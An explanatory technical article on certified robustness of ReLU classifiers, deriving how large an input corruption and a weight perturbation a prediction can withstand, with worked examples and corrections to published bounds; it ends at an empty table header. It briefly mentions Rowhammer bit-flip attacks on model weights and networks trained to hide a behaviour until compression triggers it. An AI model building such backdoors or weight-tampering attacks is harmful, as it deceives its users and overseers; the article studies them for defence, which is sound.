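# Robust flatness of trained networks: how much input corruption and weight perturbation a prediction can withstand together

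## Classification margins and the two kinds of perturbation

A neural network classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. Its output depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. After training, the predicted class for a given photograph can change if noise or an attacker alters the photograph, if something alters the weights, or if both happen. Robust flatness is how much the weights can change while the predicted class provably stays the same, even if the input is also corrupted by up to a stated amount. It is a different quantity from loss flatness, which is how little the training loss changes when the weights change, and the two need not agree.

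Much of the literature on guarantees covers only changes to the input, but in deployment, input and weight changes usually occur together. A company may compress a network to fit it on a phone, which shifts its weights slightly, and then run it on blurred pictures taken in bad light. *Compression Aware Certified Training* (2025) aims to produce networks that keep their guarantees against input changes after compression, using worst-case weight changes during training as a stand-in for the compression. Both kinds of change can shrink the gap between the winning class's score and the runner-up's, so the more an input change shrinks it, the less weight change the prediction can withstand.

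### The classifier and its margin

A feedforward ReLU classifier multiplies the input vector x by a weight matrix, replaces every negative entry of the result with zero (this step is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, with symbol σ), and passes the outcome to the next layer, which does the same with its own matrix. The last layer only multiplies. With two layers and no constant terms,

h(x) = W₂ σ(W₁x).

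The entries of h(x) are the logits, one score per class, and the predicted class is the one with the largest logit. The classification margin is the predicted class's logit minus the largest other logit. After a perturbation, the margin is still calculated for the originally predicted class, and the prediction changes once the margin becomes negative. If the margin is exactly zero, there is a tie and the prediction depends on a tie-breaking rule.

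The running example is a network with two input entries, two hidden ReLU neurons and two classes. Both weight matrices are the identity, and the input is (0.8, 0.6). Both entries are positive, so the ReLU leaves them unchanged and the logits are also (0.8, 0.6). The network predicts class 1 with a margin of 0.2.

The margin of 0.2 is a difference between logits, not a distance between inputs. Multiplying W₂ by ten changes the logits to (8, 6) and raises the margin to 2, but every input keeps its class. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, describe the margin as the distance an input must travel before its label flips. This is only loosely true, but the margin is still a useful guide within a single network. When they added uniform noise at scale 0.15 to the 100 lowest-margin images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour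 pictures, 5.86% of the labels flipped, compared with 0.04% for high-margin images. Converting a margin into a distance also requires a limit on how fast the logits can change as the input moves.

### What can change, and how to measure it

Input corruption is a vector δ of norm at most ν, added to x. It may be sensor noise or an adversarial example, which is a small change chosen to flip the prediction. A parameter perturbation is a change of norm at most ε to the trained weights.

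"Norm" here means one of several measures of size. The Euclidean norm of a vector, ‖v‖₂, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The p-norm generalises it to (Σ|vᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p) for any p ≥ 1, and as p goes to infinity it becomes the largest absolute entry. For weights, *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (Evans and Tanner, 2026) stacks the entries of all the matrices into one long vector and takes its p-norm. If only one matrix changes and p is 2, this is the Frobenius norm of the change. The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch any vector. The 2×2 identity has Frobenius norm √2 and spectral norm 1, so "a weight perturbation of size 0.1" is ambiguous unless the norm is specified.

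Weights change for quite ordinary reasons. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits and so rounds it to a nearby value. Pruning sets the smallest weights to zero. In both cases the engineer holds the old and the new weights and can simply compute the norm of the difference. (It can still go wrong: Evans and Tanner trained networks that behave normally until compression triggers a hidden behaviour.)

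A memory fault can change a weight by far more than any guarantee for small perturbations covers. A Rowhammer attack reads certain rows of a memory chip so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows. *GPUHammer* (2025) used one such flip in a graphics processor's memory to cut an image classifier's accuracy from 80% to 0.02%. The flip changed the top bit of a weight's exponent. In the 16-bit format used there, changing that bit from 0 to 1 ordinarily multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, so 0.01 becomes about 655. Flips in the mantissa, which holds the number's digits, had a negligible effect. Error-correcting memory was enough to stop earlier attacks of this kind, but *GPUThor* (2026) uses denser, non-uniform access patterns to attack processors that have it switched on.

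Analogue hardware stores each weight as the electrical conductance of a memory cell, and the conductance cannot be set exactly. *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) models this error as Gaussian noise with mean zero and a size that depends on the weight and the largest weight in its column. Conductances also drift and fluctuate afterwards. These errors can have a large effect. In *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (2026), an unmodified vision model scored 44.4% one day after programming, against 82.5% with the paper's corrections, both with 8-bit converters on the output. Such chips also round their inputs, so the inputs and weights are perturbed together.

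### From moving logits to a shrinking margin

A Lipschitz constant L limits how much the output can change per unit of change in the input:

‖h(x′) − h(x)‖ ≤ L‖x′ − x‖ for all x and x′.

The same definition applies to weights if we fix the input and put the distance between two weight settings on the right-hand side of the inequality. A local Lipschitz scale is a bound of the same form that holds only near one input or one set of weights, so it can be much smaller than the global constant.

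Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of successive layers gives a valid L for the input with little computation. In the Euclidean norm, the Lipschitz constant of a layer's matrix is its spectral norm, and that of the ReLU is 1. In the running example every factor is 1, so L = 1.

What remains is to relate the movement of the logits to the margin. Suppose a perturbation changes the logits from z to z + d, where ‖d‖₂ ≤ D. Let c be the class predicted at the start and m its margin. For any rival class j, the new gap is

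(z_c + d_c) − (z_j + d_j) = (z_c − z_j) + (d_c − d_j) ≥ m − |d_c − d_j|.

Only two entries of d appear. For any two numbers a and b, (a − b)² + (a + b)² = 2(a² + b²), and therefore

(d_c − d_j)² ≤ 2(d_c² + d_j²) ≤ 2D².

So |d_c − d_j| ≤ √2·D for every rival class j, and the margin falls by at most √2·D. The constant √2 is the smallest possible, because lowering the winner's score by D/√2 and raising the runner-up's by D/√2 reduces the margin by exactly √2·D.

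Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, proved this step for input corruption. Combined with the Lipschitz constant L, it implies that no corruption smaller than m/(√2·L) can change the prediction. The step itself depends only on how far the logits move, so it also applies when the weights change, or when the weights and the input change together.

Many papers have a 2 where this derivation has √2. The 2 comes from a cruder argument, which Bartlett and colleagues give in a few lines. The gap changes by at most |d_c| + |d_j|, neither term exceeds the largest entry of d, and the largest entry never exceeds ‖d‖ₚ, whatever p is. One constant then serves for every norm. The exact factor depends on p: it is 2^(1−1/p), as Li and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks*, state for inputs and Evans and Tanner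 for weights. The running example attains it in each of the usual norms:

| Norm of the corruption | Exact factor | Radius for margin 0.2 and L = 1 | A corruption that reaches the tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | 1 | 0.2 | (−0.2, 0) |
| p = 2 | √2 | 0.141 | (−0.1, 0.1) |
| p = ∞ | 2 | 0.1 | (−0.1, 0.1) |

In the Euclidean norm, then, the factor 2 makes the radius about 29% smaller than necessary. *Adversarial robustness of sparse local Lipschitz predictors* (Muthukumar and Sulam, 2022) uses this factor in a certificate that is Euclidean throughout. Replacing it with √2 would increase the margin term in that paper's radius by 41%, with no other change to the proof.

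Putting a factor on the wrong side of the margin condition does more harm than using a loose one. *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018) gives the condition for the ∞-norm as margin > Kε/2, where K is the Lipschitz constant and ε here bounds the input change. With K = 1 and a margin of 0.2, the running example would count as safe for every corruption below 0.4, but a corruption of 0.11 already flips the prediction by taking the input to (0.69, 0.71). The condition should be margin > 2Kε.

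The gap between classes c and j depends only on the difference between their two rows in the final matrix, so the length of that difference can replace √2 times the spectral norm. The resulting bound is never looser than the √2 formula and can be much tighter. Tsuzuku and colleagues offer it as their second certificate, and *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) proves the row bound in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. If the final matrix in the running example has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), the logits become (2.2, 2.0) and the margin is still 0.2, but the spectral norm is now 3, so the √2 formula certifies only 0.047. Using the row difference (1, −1), which has length √2, recovers 0.141.

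### Certified radius, true radius and the size of an attack

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a stated set changes the prediction, and the certified radius is the perturbation size it covers. The true radius is the distance at which the prediction really can change. Any attack that succeeds has a size too, and that size is at least the true radius. Hence

certified radius ≤ true radius ≤ size of any successful attack.

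In the running example, we can find the true input radius exactly. The Lipschitz argument shows that no corruption shorter than 0.2/√2 ≈ 0.141 can change the class. The corruption (−0.1, 0.1) has this length and moves the input to (0.7, 0.7), where the logits tie, and going any further in that direction makes class 2 win. The radius is therefore 0.141. Other methods can give valid but looser bounds. Using the factor 2 instead of √2 certifies a radius of only 0.1, and an attack that only lowers the first entry, say by 0.25, shows only that the radius is at most 0.25. A corruption of length 0.1 in the worst direction reduces the margin from 0.2 to 0.059, so any change to the weights must then reduce it by less than 0.059 to be sure of keeping the prediction.

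*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) states its certificate for corruptions up to and including the radius, but the certificate can fail when a corruption produces a tie. If the example's input is changed to (0.6, 0.8), class 2 wins, but a corruption of exactly 0.141 can produce a tie that a lowest-index rule awards to class 1. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) avoids this problem by using a strict inequality in its version of the theorem.

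The true radius is harder to compute for networks of realistic size. Deciding whether a ReLU network's prediction survives every corruption of a given size is NP-complete, and the running time of the known exact methods can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Usually only a lower bound from a certificate and an upper bound from an attack are available, and they can be far apart. Tsuzuku and colleagues measured both on a small image classifier. After ordinary training, the median certified radius was 0.012, while DeepFool, an attack that searches for the nearest change of class, needed a median perturbation of 0.97. The typical true radius could have been anywhere in that eighty-fold range. Most of the gap seems to have come from the computed bound on the Lipschitz constant, which was about 40 times the steepest slope they could find. They then trained the network to give the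 correct class a margin proportional to the network's own Lipschitz bound. The median certified radius rose to 1.02, more than the size of the typical successful attack on the ordinary network, and the attacks that still worked were typically 1.72 times the certified size.

Luo and colleagues point out that closing such a gap with the steepest slope found by sampling, as in the CLEVER method, gives no formal certificate. Sampling can miss the steepest place, which makes the computed radius too large.

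A certificate also doesn't show whether the prediction is correct. If the correct label for (0.8, 0.6) is class 2, the radius of 0.141 still holds, but it guarantees that the network stays wrong. Tsuzuku and colleagues, like Evans and Tanner, measure the margin from the true class, so a misclassified input has a negative margin and gets no radius. Measuring from the predicted class needs no label, so it can be used after deployment, but it also gives radii to misclassified inputs. Brau and colleagues therefore report certified robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that are both classified correctly and certified at a chosen radius.

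## Local sensitivity to changes in the input

The certificate m/(√2·L) requires a value for the Lipschitz constant L, which ordinary training does not provide. The product of the layers' spectral norms is a valid upper bound on L and takes little compute, but for most trained networks it is far too large, so the certified radius is far too small. A local Lipschitz scale can provide a tighter value for L.

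### Why multiplying layer norms is pessimistic

Multiplying the spectral norms of two layers gives their true combined stretch only if the first layer maps its most-stretched direction onto the direction the second layer stretches most. Suppose the first layer multiplies the first entry by 10 and leaves the second alone, while the second layer multiplies the second entry by 10 and leaves the first alone. Each matrix has spectral norm 10 and the product of the norms is 100, but no change to the input grows by more than a factor of 10. The certified radius is then a tenth of what it could be. The error compounds with depth. If each of ten layers contributes a factor 1.5 times too large, the product is about 58 times too large.

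ReLUs make the product even looser. A neuron whose weighted sum is clearly negative outputs zero both before and after a small corruption, so it passes on none of the change, but its weights still count towards the spectral norm. In a two-layer network that Muthukumar and Sulam trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, at most half the neurons in each layer were active for any test image.

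A certificate can delete the inactive neurons and use the norm of the remaining weights, but to be valid it must also limit the corruption to a size at which the deleted neurons stay off. Otherwise, a neuron that is only just off may turn on after a tiny corruption, and its weights would affect the output again.

### The distance to activation

Muthukumar and Sulam write the classifier as h(x) = AΦ(x), where Φ(x) is the output of the last hidden layer and A is the final weight matrix. Hidden neuron i receives a vector t from the layer below and computes wᵢ·t + bᵢ, where wᵢ is the neuron's row of its layer's weight matrix and bᵢ is a constant called the bias. The neuron is on if this sum is positive.

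Suppose neuron i is off and the corruption changes t by γ. The sum rises by wᵢ·γ, which is at most ‖wᵢ‖₂‖γ‖₂ by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. So the neuron stays off whenever

‖γ‖₂ ≤ |wᵢ·t + bᵢ| / ‖wᵢ‖₂.

The right-hand side is the Euclidean distance from t to the boundary where the neuron turns on. Because the sum is divided by the length of the row, a sum of −1.5 with a row of length 3 gives the same distance, 0.5, as a sum of −0.5 with a row of length 1.

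Now choose a set I of off neurons. They all stay off as long as γ is no longer than the smallest distance in the set, and this smallest distance is the local radius of the layer:

r = min over i in I of |wᵢ·t + bᵢ| / ‖wᵢ‖₂.

If the set I must contain s neurons, choosing the s neurons furthest from activation gives the largest radius. Finding them requires one normalisation and a sort in addition to the normal forward pass. For corruption in the ∞-norm, the same argument works with the sum of the absolute values of the entries of wᵢ in the denominator.

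Inside the local radius, the neurons in I output zero both before and after the change, so they contribute nothing to the difference. Every other neuron's output moves by no more than its sum does, because a ReLU never enlarges a difference. If W_J is the matrix left after deleting the rows in I, then

‖σ(W(t + γ) + b) − σ(Wt + b)‖₂ ≤ ‖W_J γ‖₂ ≤ ‖W_J‖₂ ‖γ‖₂.

The reduced norm ‖W_J‖₂ is the layer's local Lipschitz scale, l. Deleting rows cannot raise a spectral norm, so l is never larger than the full norm.

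A map is sparse local Lipschitz (SLL) at x if there are s outputs, a radius r and a scale l such that, for every input within r of x, those s outputs stay at zero and the whole output changes by at most l times the input's distance from x. The number s is called the sparsity level. When s = 0, the radius is infinite and l is the ordinary global Lipschitz constant, so the global analysis is a special case. The definition also covers sparse coding, which represents an input by a few entries of a learned dictionary, and in that case it reproduces an earlier certificate.

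### The certificate and its trade-off

If m is the margin, the certified radius of Muthukumar and Sulam is

min{ r, m / (2‖A‖₂ l) }.

The first term keeps the corruption inside the region where the scale l is valid. The second stops the logits from moving far enough to use up the margin (the factor 2 could be replaced by √2).

To put numbers on this, take the running example, with input (0.8, 0.6), and add two hidden neurons that are off at that input:

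| Neuron | Row of W | Bias | Sum at (0.8, 0.6) | Distance to activation | Class it feeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.8 | already on | 1 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.6 | already on | 2 |
| 3 | (0, 3) | −3.3 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4 | (2, 0) | −1.64 | −0.04 | 0.02 | 2 |

Each logit is the sum of the neurons that feed it, so A has rows (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1), and its spectral norm is √2. The logits are still (0.8, 0.6) and the margin is still 0.2. There are three sparsity levels to choose from:

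| Deleted neurons | Local radius r | Local scale l | Margin term | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | no limit | 3.16 | 0.022 | 0.022 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 2.24 | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.071 | 0.020 |

Deleting neuron 3 adds no restriction, since its distance of 0.5 is far larger than anything the margin term allows. Also deleting neuron 4 reduces the scale by more than half, but the result then holds only within 0.02, which makes the certificate worse than with no deletion.

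The true radius is 0.141, so even the best of the three, 0.032, is less than a quarter of it. Using √2 would raise 0.032 to 0.045. The rest of the shortfall comes from multiplying ‖A‖₂ by l, two worst-case values that don't occur together, and from counting neuron 4 in every direction when only an increase in the first input entry can turn it on.

Robust flatness fixes the corruption size ν in advance, so we can simply delete every off neuron whose distance is at least ν. With ν = 0.01, both neurons can be deleted. The scale is then 1, and the corruption lowers the margin by at most 2·√2·0.01 ≈ 0.028, leaving at least 0.172. Without deletion, the guaranteed margin would be only 0.111. The same argument would also justify deleting the columns of A that read from the deleted neurons, though the published formula keeps all of A. Deleting them in this example would reduce ‖A‖₂ from √2 to 1 and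 leave a margin of at least 0.18.

### Several layers

In a deeper network, a corruption of size ν reaches the second layer as a change of size at most l₁ν, and the third as a change of size at most l₁l₂ν. The chosen neurons in the second layer therefore stay off if l₁ν ≤ r₂, and so on up the network. The overall radius and scale are

r = min{ r₁, r₂/l₁, r₃/(l₁l₂), … } and l = l₁l₂l₃…

From the second layer on, each weight matrix loses columns as well as rows. A neuron that stays off in the first layer outputs zero before and after the corruption, so the second-layer weights that multiply its output have no effect on the change. If half the neurons in two successive 500-neuron layers stay off, the matrix between them shrinks from 500 × 500 to 250 × 250.

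Muthukumar and Sulam prove this rule as a lemma, but their final certificate for ReLU networks contains a slip. It divides the radius of layer k by the scales of all layers up to and including k, whereas the lemma divides only by the scales up to layer k − 1. The extra division only makes the radius smaller than necessary if layer k's scale is above 1, but if the scale is below 1, the radius is too large and the certificate can be false.

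The published formula for the local radius fails on a network with a single input entry, x = 0.5. The network's two hidden neurons compute 0.1x + 0.95 and 10x − 6, and each is the logit of one class. The first is on, with value 1. The second is off, with a sum of −1 and a distance to activation of 0.1. Deleting the second leaves a scale of 0.1, so the formula gives a local radius of 0.1/0.1 = 1. Since the margin term is 5, the formula certifies every corruption up to 1. But a corruption of 0.3 moves the input to 0.8, where the logits are 1.03 and 2, and the prediction flips. The lemma's rule gives a radius of 0.1, which is correct.

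The same paper identifies layers with a reduced norm below 1 and a full norm above 1 as a case where the sparse analysis gains most. These are also the layers where the error can cause problems. The paper's procedure for choosing sparsity levels follows the lemma, so the error should not affect the experiments.

Within the combined radius, the full network computes exactly the same function as a smaller one built from the remaining rows and columns, so the reduced network is a pruning that is valid near one input. It is still nonlinear, because neurons outside the chosen sets can switch on and off. An older approach uses the region around x in which the network is linear, which ends as soon as any neuron switches. In the four-neuron layer, neuron 4 would limit that region to a radius of 0.02, while leaving neuron 4 in the reduced network gives a radius of 0.5. The reduced network's Lipschitz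 constant can be bounded by multiplying its norms or by any other method.

### Searching for the sparsity levels

With two hidden layers of 500 neurons there are about 250,000 combinations of sparsity levels, and every further layer of that width multiplies the number by about 500. Muthukumar and Sulam avoid trying them all by guessing the radius instead. For a guess ν, the procedure is:

1. In the first layer, delete every off neuron whose distance to activation is at least ν.
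2. Compute the reduced norm l₁. The change that reaches the next layer is at most l₁ν.
3. Do the same in each later layer, with the updated size of the change in place of ν.
4. Accept the guess if ν ≤ m/(2‖A‖₂ l), where l is the product of the reduced norms.

The search tries a larger ν after an accepted guess and a smaller ν after a rejected one. This works because a larger guess permits fewer deletions, which raises l and lowers the right-hand side of the test, so once one guess fails, all larger ones fail too. Deleting as many neurons as possible at each layer is the best choice because it shrinks the change that reaches later layers, which allows more deletions there. Therefore, if the test rejects ν, no other choice of sparsity levels can certify it with this formula.

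In the four-neuron layer, the search starts on the interval from 0 to ‖x‖₂ = 1. The guesses 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625 all fail, because only neuron 3 can be removed and the right-hand side is 0.0316. The fifth guess, 0.03125, passes, and later guesses converge to 0.0316. The search takes about 20 steps to get within 10⁻⁶, the tolerance used in the experiments. The upper limit ‖x‖₂ makes sense for networks without biases, because a corruption of −x turns the input into zero and makes all the logits equal. With biases, the true radius can be larger, and then the search leaves some of it uncertified.

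Each guess requires new spectral norms, and they differ from input to input. For quick certification of many inputs, the paper offers a bound that depends only on how many rows and columns remain:

‖W_J‖₂ ≤ √(1 + μ) · (length of the longest row).

Here μ, the reduced babel function, is the largest total overlap that one row can have with the others, taken over all sets of rows and columns of the permitted size. The overlap of two rows is the absolute cosine of the angle between them. If the rows are at right angles, μ = 0 and the bound is the length of the longest row. An engineer can compute these bounds once and reuse them, but each bound has to cover the worst set of its size. The rows of the four-neuron layer form two parallel pairs, so μ stays at 1 and the bound at 4.24 whether one or two neurons are removed. The actual norm is 2.24 with one removed and 1 with two removed.

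### The experiments on digits and house numbers

Muthukumar and Sulam tested the method, which they called SparseLip, on fully connected networks with two hidden layers of 500 neurons. They trained on MNIST and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, for 2,000 steps of 100 images each, fewer than four passes through either training set. They trained some of the networks with an orthogonality penalty, at one of three strengths. The penalty rescales each row of a weight matrix to length 1 and then increases with the overlap between rows.

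The comparison with FastLip and RecurJac used certified accuracy on held-out images at increasing corruption sizes. Both methods bound the network's Jacobian (the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs) by propagating bounds on each entry through the layers.

Without the penalty, RecurJac certified the most, and SparseLip was about level with FastLip. With it, SparseLip did best on MNIST and was among the best on SVHN, while RecurJac and FastLip both dropped significantly. The penalty also improved accuracy under actual attacks, so RecurJac and FastLip certified less even though the networks had become more robust to attack. A likely reason for the drop is that bounds on individual entries add up absolute values over hundreds of neurons and don't benefit from the rows being at right angles, whereas a spectral norm does. SparseLip was also considerably faster in a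 timing test on networks of varying depth with 100 neurons per layer.

These networks are small by current standards, and the paper left convolutional ones to later work. The gain over the global constant was also moderate, typically a factor of two to three. That would close only a small part of the eighty-fold gap between certificate and attack that Tsuzuku and colleagues found on an ordinary classifier.

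*Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds* (2021) also removes rows and columns for neurons whose output cannot change under the corruption, but does so during training. It replaces the ReLU with a version that also has an upper cap, so that a neuron can be constant at either zero or the cap. It also adds a loss term that rewards constant neurons, so training can create more neurons to remove.

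### Lipschitz certification in 2026

Methods for bounding the Lipschitz constant of a trained network still trade computation against tightness. Luo and colleagues describe the product of spectral norms as quick to compute but loose. SeqLip tightens it by accounting for how the most-stretched directions of neighbouring layers align, and LipSDP obtains a stronger bound by solving a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation problem. LipMIP requires the most computation. It uses integer programming to find the exact local Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network in a bounded region, but only for small networks.

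Much of the progress since has come from changing the networks. If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, the certificate is simply m/√2, available from a single forward pass. Brau and colleagues describe three ways to get there: a penalty during training, which only brings the weights close to the constraint; a formula that turns unconstrained parameters into weights that satisfy it; and an optimiser that never leaves the set of orthogonal matrices. (One of the layer designs in their review has the abbreviation SLL, but it is unrelated to sparse local Lipschitzness.)

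In their comparison on one CIFAR-10 image, an ordinary ResNet-56, a convolutional network with 56 layers, had a margin of 10.2 that fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network had a certified radius of about 0.24 for the same image. Such networks must still be trained with a loss that rewards large margins, since otherwise their certified radii are correct but close to zero. On CIFAR-10, each doubling of the training set also adds about 5% to certified robust accuracy.

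*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled this kind of network to between one and two billion parameters on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and improved certified robust accuracy over earlier Lipschitz networks by up to 8% at a radius of 1. Its activation function is based on the absolute value. Another popular choice, GroupSort, sorts its inputs in small groups. Neither function has a flat region in which a neuron stays off, so sparse local analysis has no inactive neurons to delete. The analysis remains useful for ReLU networks, including ordinary ones trained without constraints on their weights.

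The sensitivity of transformers is harder to bound. Standard attention, the operation by which a transformer combines information from different parts of its input, has no global Lipschitz constant, because the input determines the weights that multiply it. One replacement, which scores pairs of positions by distance instead of dot product, has a bound, but Luo and colleagues report that this bound grows with the sequence length n as √n·log n. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates comparable to those of convolutional networks.

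Numerical errors can also invalidate a certificate whose theorem is correct. Power iteration, the usual way to compute a spectral norm, approaches the answer from below, so stopping early gives too small a norm and too large a radius. Gram iteration avoids this by approaching from above. Other flaws have been found in the code of GloRo, a method for training certified networks. In one demonstration, the certifier passed 98.42% of the MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although attacks found adversarial examples inside that radius. LipNeXt trains in reduced precision, so whether its Lipschitz constant is valid depends on rounding throughout the pipeline. A sparse local certificate is more exposed to such errors than a 1-Lipschitz network with fixed weights, because it needs new reduced norms for every input, and underestimating any of them can invalidate the radius.

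## How far the weights can move before the class changes

If the input stays fixed at x and the weights change from θ to θ + Δθ, the margin argument still applies, with a Lipschitz constant for the weights in place of the one for the input. A valid constant is harder to find for the weights than for the input, because the weights of different layers multiply each other.

### The margin bound in weight space

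Suppose that for this one input

‖h(x; θ + Δθ) − h(x; θ)‖ₚ ≤ L‖Δθ‖ₚ

for every weight change under consideration. Evans and Tanner prove that Δθ can then change the class only if

m ≤ 2^((p−1)/p) · L · ‖Δθ‖ₚ,

where m is the margin. The proof is the one given earlier for the Euclidean norm, with one step generalised. If the logits change by d and class j overtakes the original class c, then |d_c − d_j| ≥ m, and because |t|^p is a convex function of t,

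|d_c − d_j|^p ≤ 2^(p−1) (|d_c|^p + |d_j|^p) ≤ 2^(p−1) (L‖Δθ‖ₚ)^p,

and taking p-th roots gives the bound. It follows that no weight change smaller than m/(2^((p−1)/p)·L) can change the class. The theorem holds for any architecture and any combination of layers, provided that L is valid.

### A valid L for one layer

Suppose only the matrix W of one layer changes. The vector z that enters this layer comes from earlier layers, so it stays the same. A change ΔW moves the layer's output by ΔW·z, whose length is at most ‖ΔW‖_F‖z‖₂, where ‖ΔW‖_F is the Frobenius norm. If the rest of the network, the downstream map, has Lipschitz constant K, then the logits move by at most K‖z‖₂‖ΔW‖_F. Hence

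L = K‖z‖₂.

No layer follows the last one, so K = 1 there. In the running example, z = (0.8, 0.6) has length 1, so L = 1 and the last-layer radius is 0.2/√2 ≈ 0.141. Lowering the first row of W₂ by (0.08, 0.06) and raising the second row by the same amount reaches this radius. The change has Frobenius norm 0.141 and rank one, since both rows are multiples of z, and it turns the logits into (0.7, 0.7). A larger change in the same direction switches the prediction to class 2. A rank-one change of this kind exists for every network and input, so the last layer's true radius in the Euclidean norm is always m/(√2‖z‖₂).

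The other norms work the same way, with ‖z‖₂ replaced by the q-norm of z, where 1/p + 1/q = 1:

| Norm of the weight change | L | Factor | Last-layer radius | A change that reaches the tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.25 | lower one weight, the top-left, by 0.25 |
| p = 2 | 1 | √2 | 0.141 | the rank-one change above |
| p = ∞ | 1.4 | 2 | 0.071 | lower both weights in row 1 and raise both in row 2 by 0.071 |

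The last row applies most directly to quantisation. Rounding moves each weight by at most half a grid step, so rounding W₂ to any grid with steps of 0.14 or less can't change this prediction.

### Why several layers have no single L

If both matrices of the running example change, the bound needs an extra term. Let the change to W₁ have size a and the change to W₂ size b. The hidden vector moves by at most a, so its length is at most 1 + a, and the logits move by at most

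a + b(1 + a) = a + b + ab.

For a total size ε = √(a² + b²), this is at most √2·ε + ε²/2. The prediction is safe as long as √2 times that stays below 0.2, which gives a certified radius of 0.0967. Minimising numerically over both matrices puts the true radius at about 0.1003. It is smaller than 0.141 because the two layers can share the work. (Evans and Tanner prove the general version: freeing more layers can never raise the smallest change that achieves a given output, since the extra layers can always stay put.)

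The term ε²/2 grows faster than ε. No single L can therefore cover all weight changes once two layers move together, and the hypothesis of the theorem only makes sense within a bounded region. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) proves a bound of this restricted kind. If every weight stays between −B and B, with B at least 1, and the input entries lie between −1 and 1, then for ReLU networks in the ∞-norm

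L = (2·B·d)^k · n,

where d is the largest layer width, k the number of hidden layers and n the number of weights and biases. In the running example this is about 48, which certifies a change of 0.0021 in every weight at once. The true figure is 0.0357. A factor of 17 would be tolerable, but the constant grows exponentially with depth. For a network with ten layers, two inputs, four classes and hidden width 32, it exceeds 10²⁰, and no realistic margin would leave a useful radius.

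### The smallest change for a chosen output

Evans and Tanner also solve a narrower problem exactly. They find the smallest change to a single layer that produces new logits ỹ fixed in advance.

The first step is to work backwards. If the downstream map is invertible near the current point, it determines which vector the layer must output in order to produce ỹ. Let v be the difference between that vector and the layer's present output. The change must satisfy ΔW·z = v, and since ‖ΔW·z‖₂ ≤ ‖ΔW‖_F‖z‖₂, no solution can be smaller than ‖v‖₂/‖z‖₂. The matrix

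ΔW* = v zᵀ / ‖z‖₂²

attains this value.

For several inputs at once, put their z vectors into the columns of a matrix R and the required differences into the columns of V. The solution becomes

ΔW* = V R†,

where R† is the Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse, a substitute for the inverse that exists for every matrix. For a single column z it is zᵀ/‖z‖₂², so this formula contains the earlier one. Every other solution has the form V R† + Q with QR = 0. The two parts are orthogonal, so their squared norms add, and Q = 0 is best. If no exact solution exists, the formula gives the least-squares one.

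Changing one input's class can take a much larger weight change if the logits of other inputs must stay the same. In the running example, if W₂ must change the class of (0.8, 0.6) without changing the logits of a second input, (0.6, 0.8), the weight change can act only on the part of (0.8, 0.6) at right angles to the second input. The two inputs point in nearly the same direction, so this part has length only 0.28, and the size of the change needed for a tie rises from 0.141 to 0.141/0.28 ≈ 0.505. In matrix terms, R has a small singular value and R† a large one.

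### Bounds from above and below

The formula gives the exact minimum perturbation of a layer for one target output, but any output in which another class wins would also change the class. The result is therefore an upper bound on the smallest perturbation of that layer that changes the class, while the Lipschitz bound is a lower bound. Evans and Tanner choose a target that lowers the winning class's output and raises the runner-up's by equal amounts, each slightly more than m/2. This target requires the smallest perturbation in the last layer, but it can be a poor choice for earlier layers.

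Replace the final matrix of the running example with one whose rows are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.2). The logits are still (0.8, 0.6) and the margin is still 0.2. Now perturb only the first layer:

| Method | Size of change in W₁ |
|---|---|
| Lipschitz bound, with K = 1.17 | 0.121 |
| True radius | 0.447 |
| Exact formula, equal-shift target | 0.806 |

The equal-shift target requires the second logit to rise by 0.1 while the first falls by 0.1, and the second logit is hard to raise. Letting both logits fall to 0.4 takes a smaller perturbation. The row-difference certificate from the input case also works here. The two rows differ by (0.4, −0.2), which has length 0.447, so the certificate gives the true radius, 0.2/0.447. It can therefore remove most of the slack in the Lipschitz bound without an inverse.

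The invertibility assumption is strong. A ReLU has no inverse on negative numbers, but Evans and Tanner note that the formula still applies if every entry entering the ReLU is positive both before and after the change, since the ReLU then acts as the identity. Pooling, which replaces a patch of values with their maximum or average, also has no inverse. For pooling, they pick one of the vectors that would produce the target, which gives an upper bound on the minimum.

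The same caution applies to ordinary networks that narrow towards the output. If a layer has 500 neurons and the network has 10 classes, many different 500-entry vectors produce the same logits. The paper's appendix allows for this and requires only that a suitable vector exist nearby. But the proof treats the chosen vector as the only one. The result is the minimum only if that vector is the nearest one to the layer's current output, and any other choice gives an upper bound.

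### Tests on five and ten layers

Evans and Tanner checked the exact formula on a five-layer network that sorts points in the plane into four classes. Its activation is LeakyReLU, which is invertible because it multiplies negative numbers by a small slope instead of replacing them with zero. For one input, they computed ΔW* for each layer. They then retrained each layer separately to give the runner-up class, using three strengths of penalty on the size of the change.

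| Layer | Size from the formula | Largest change that kept the class | Smallest change that flipped it |
|---|---|---|---|
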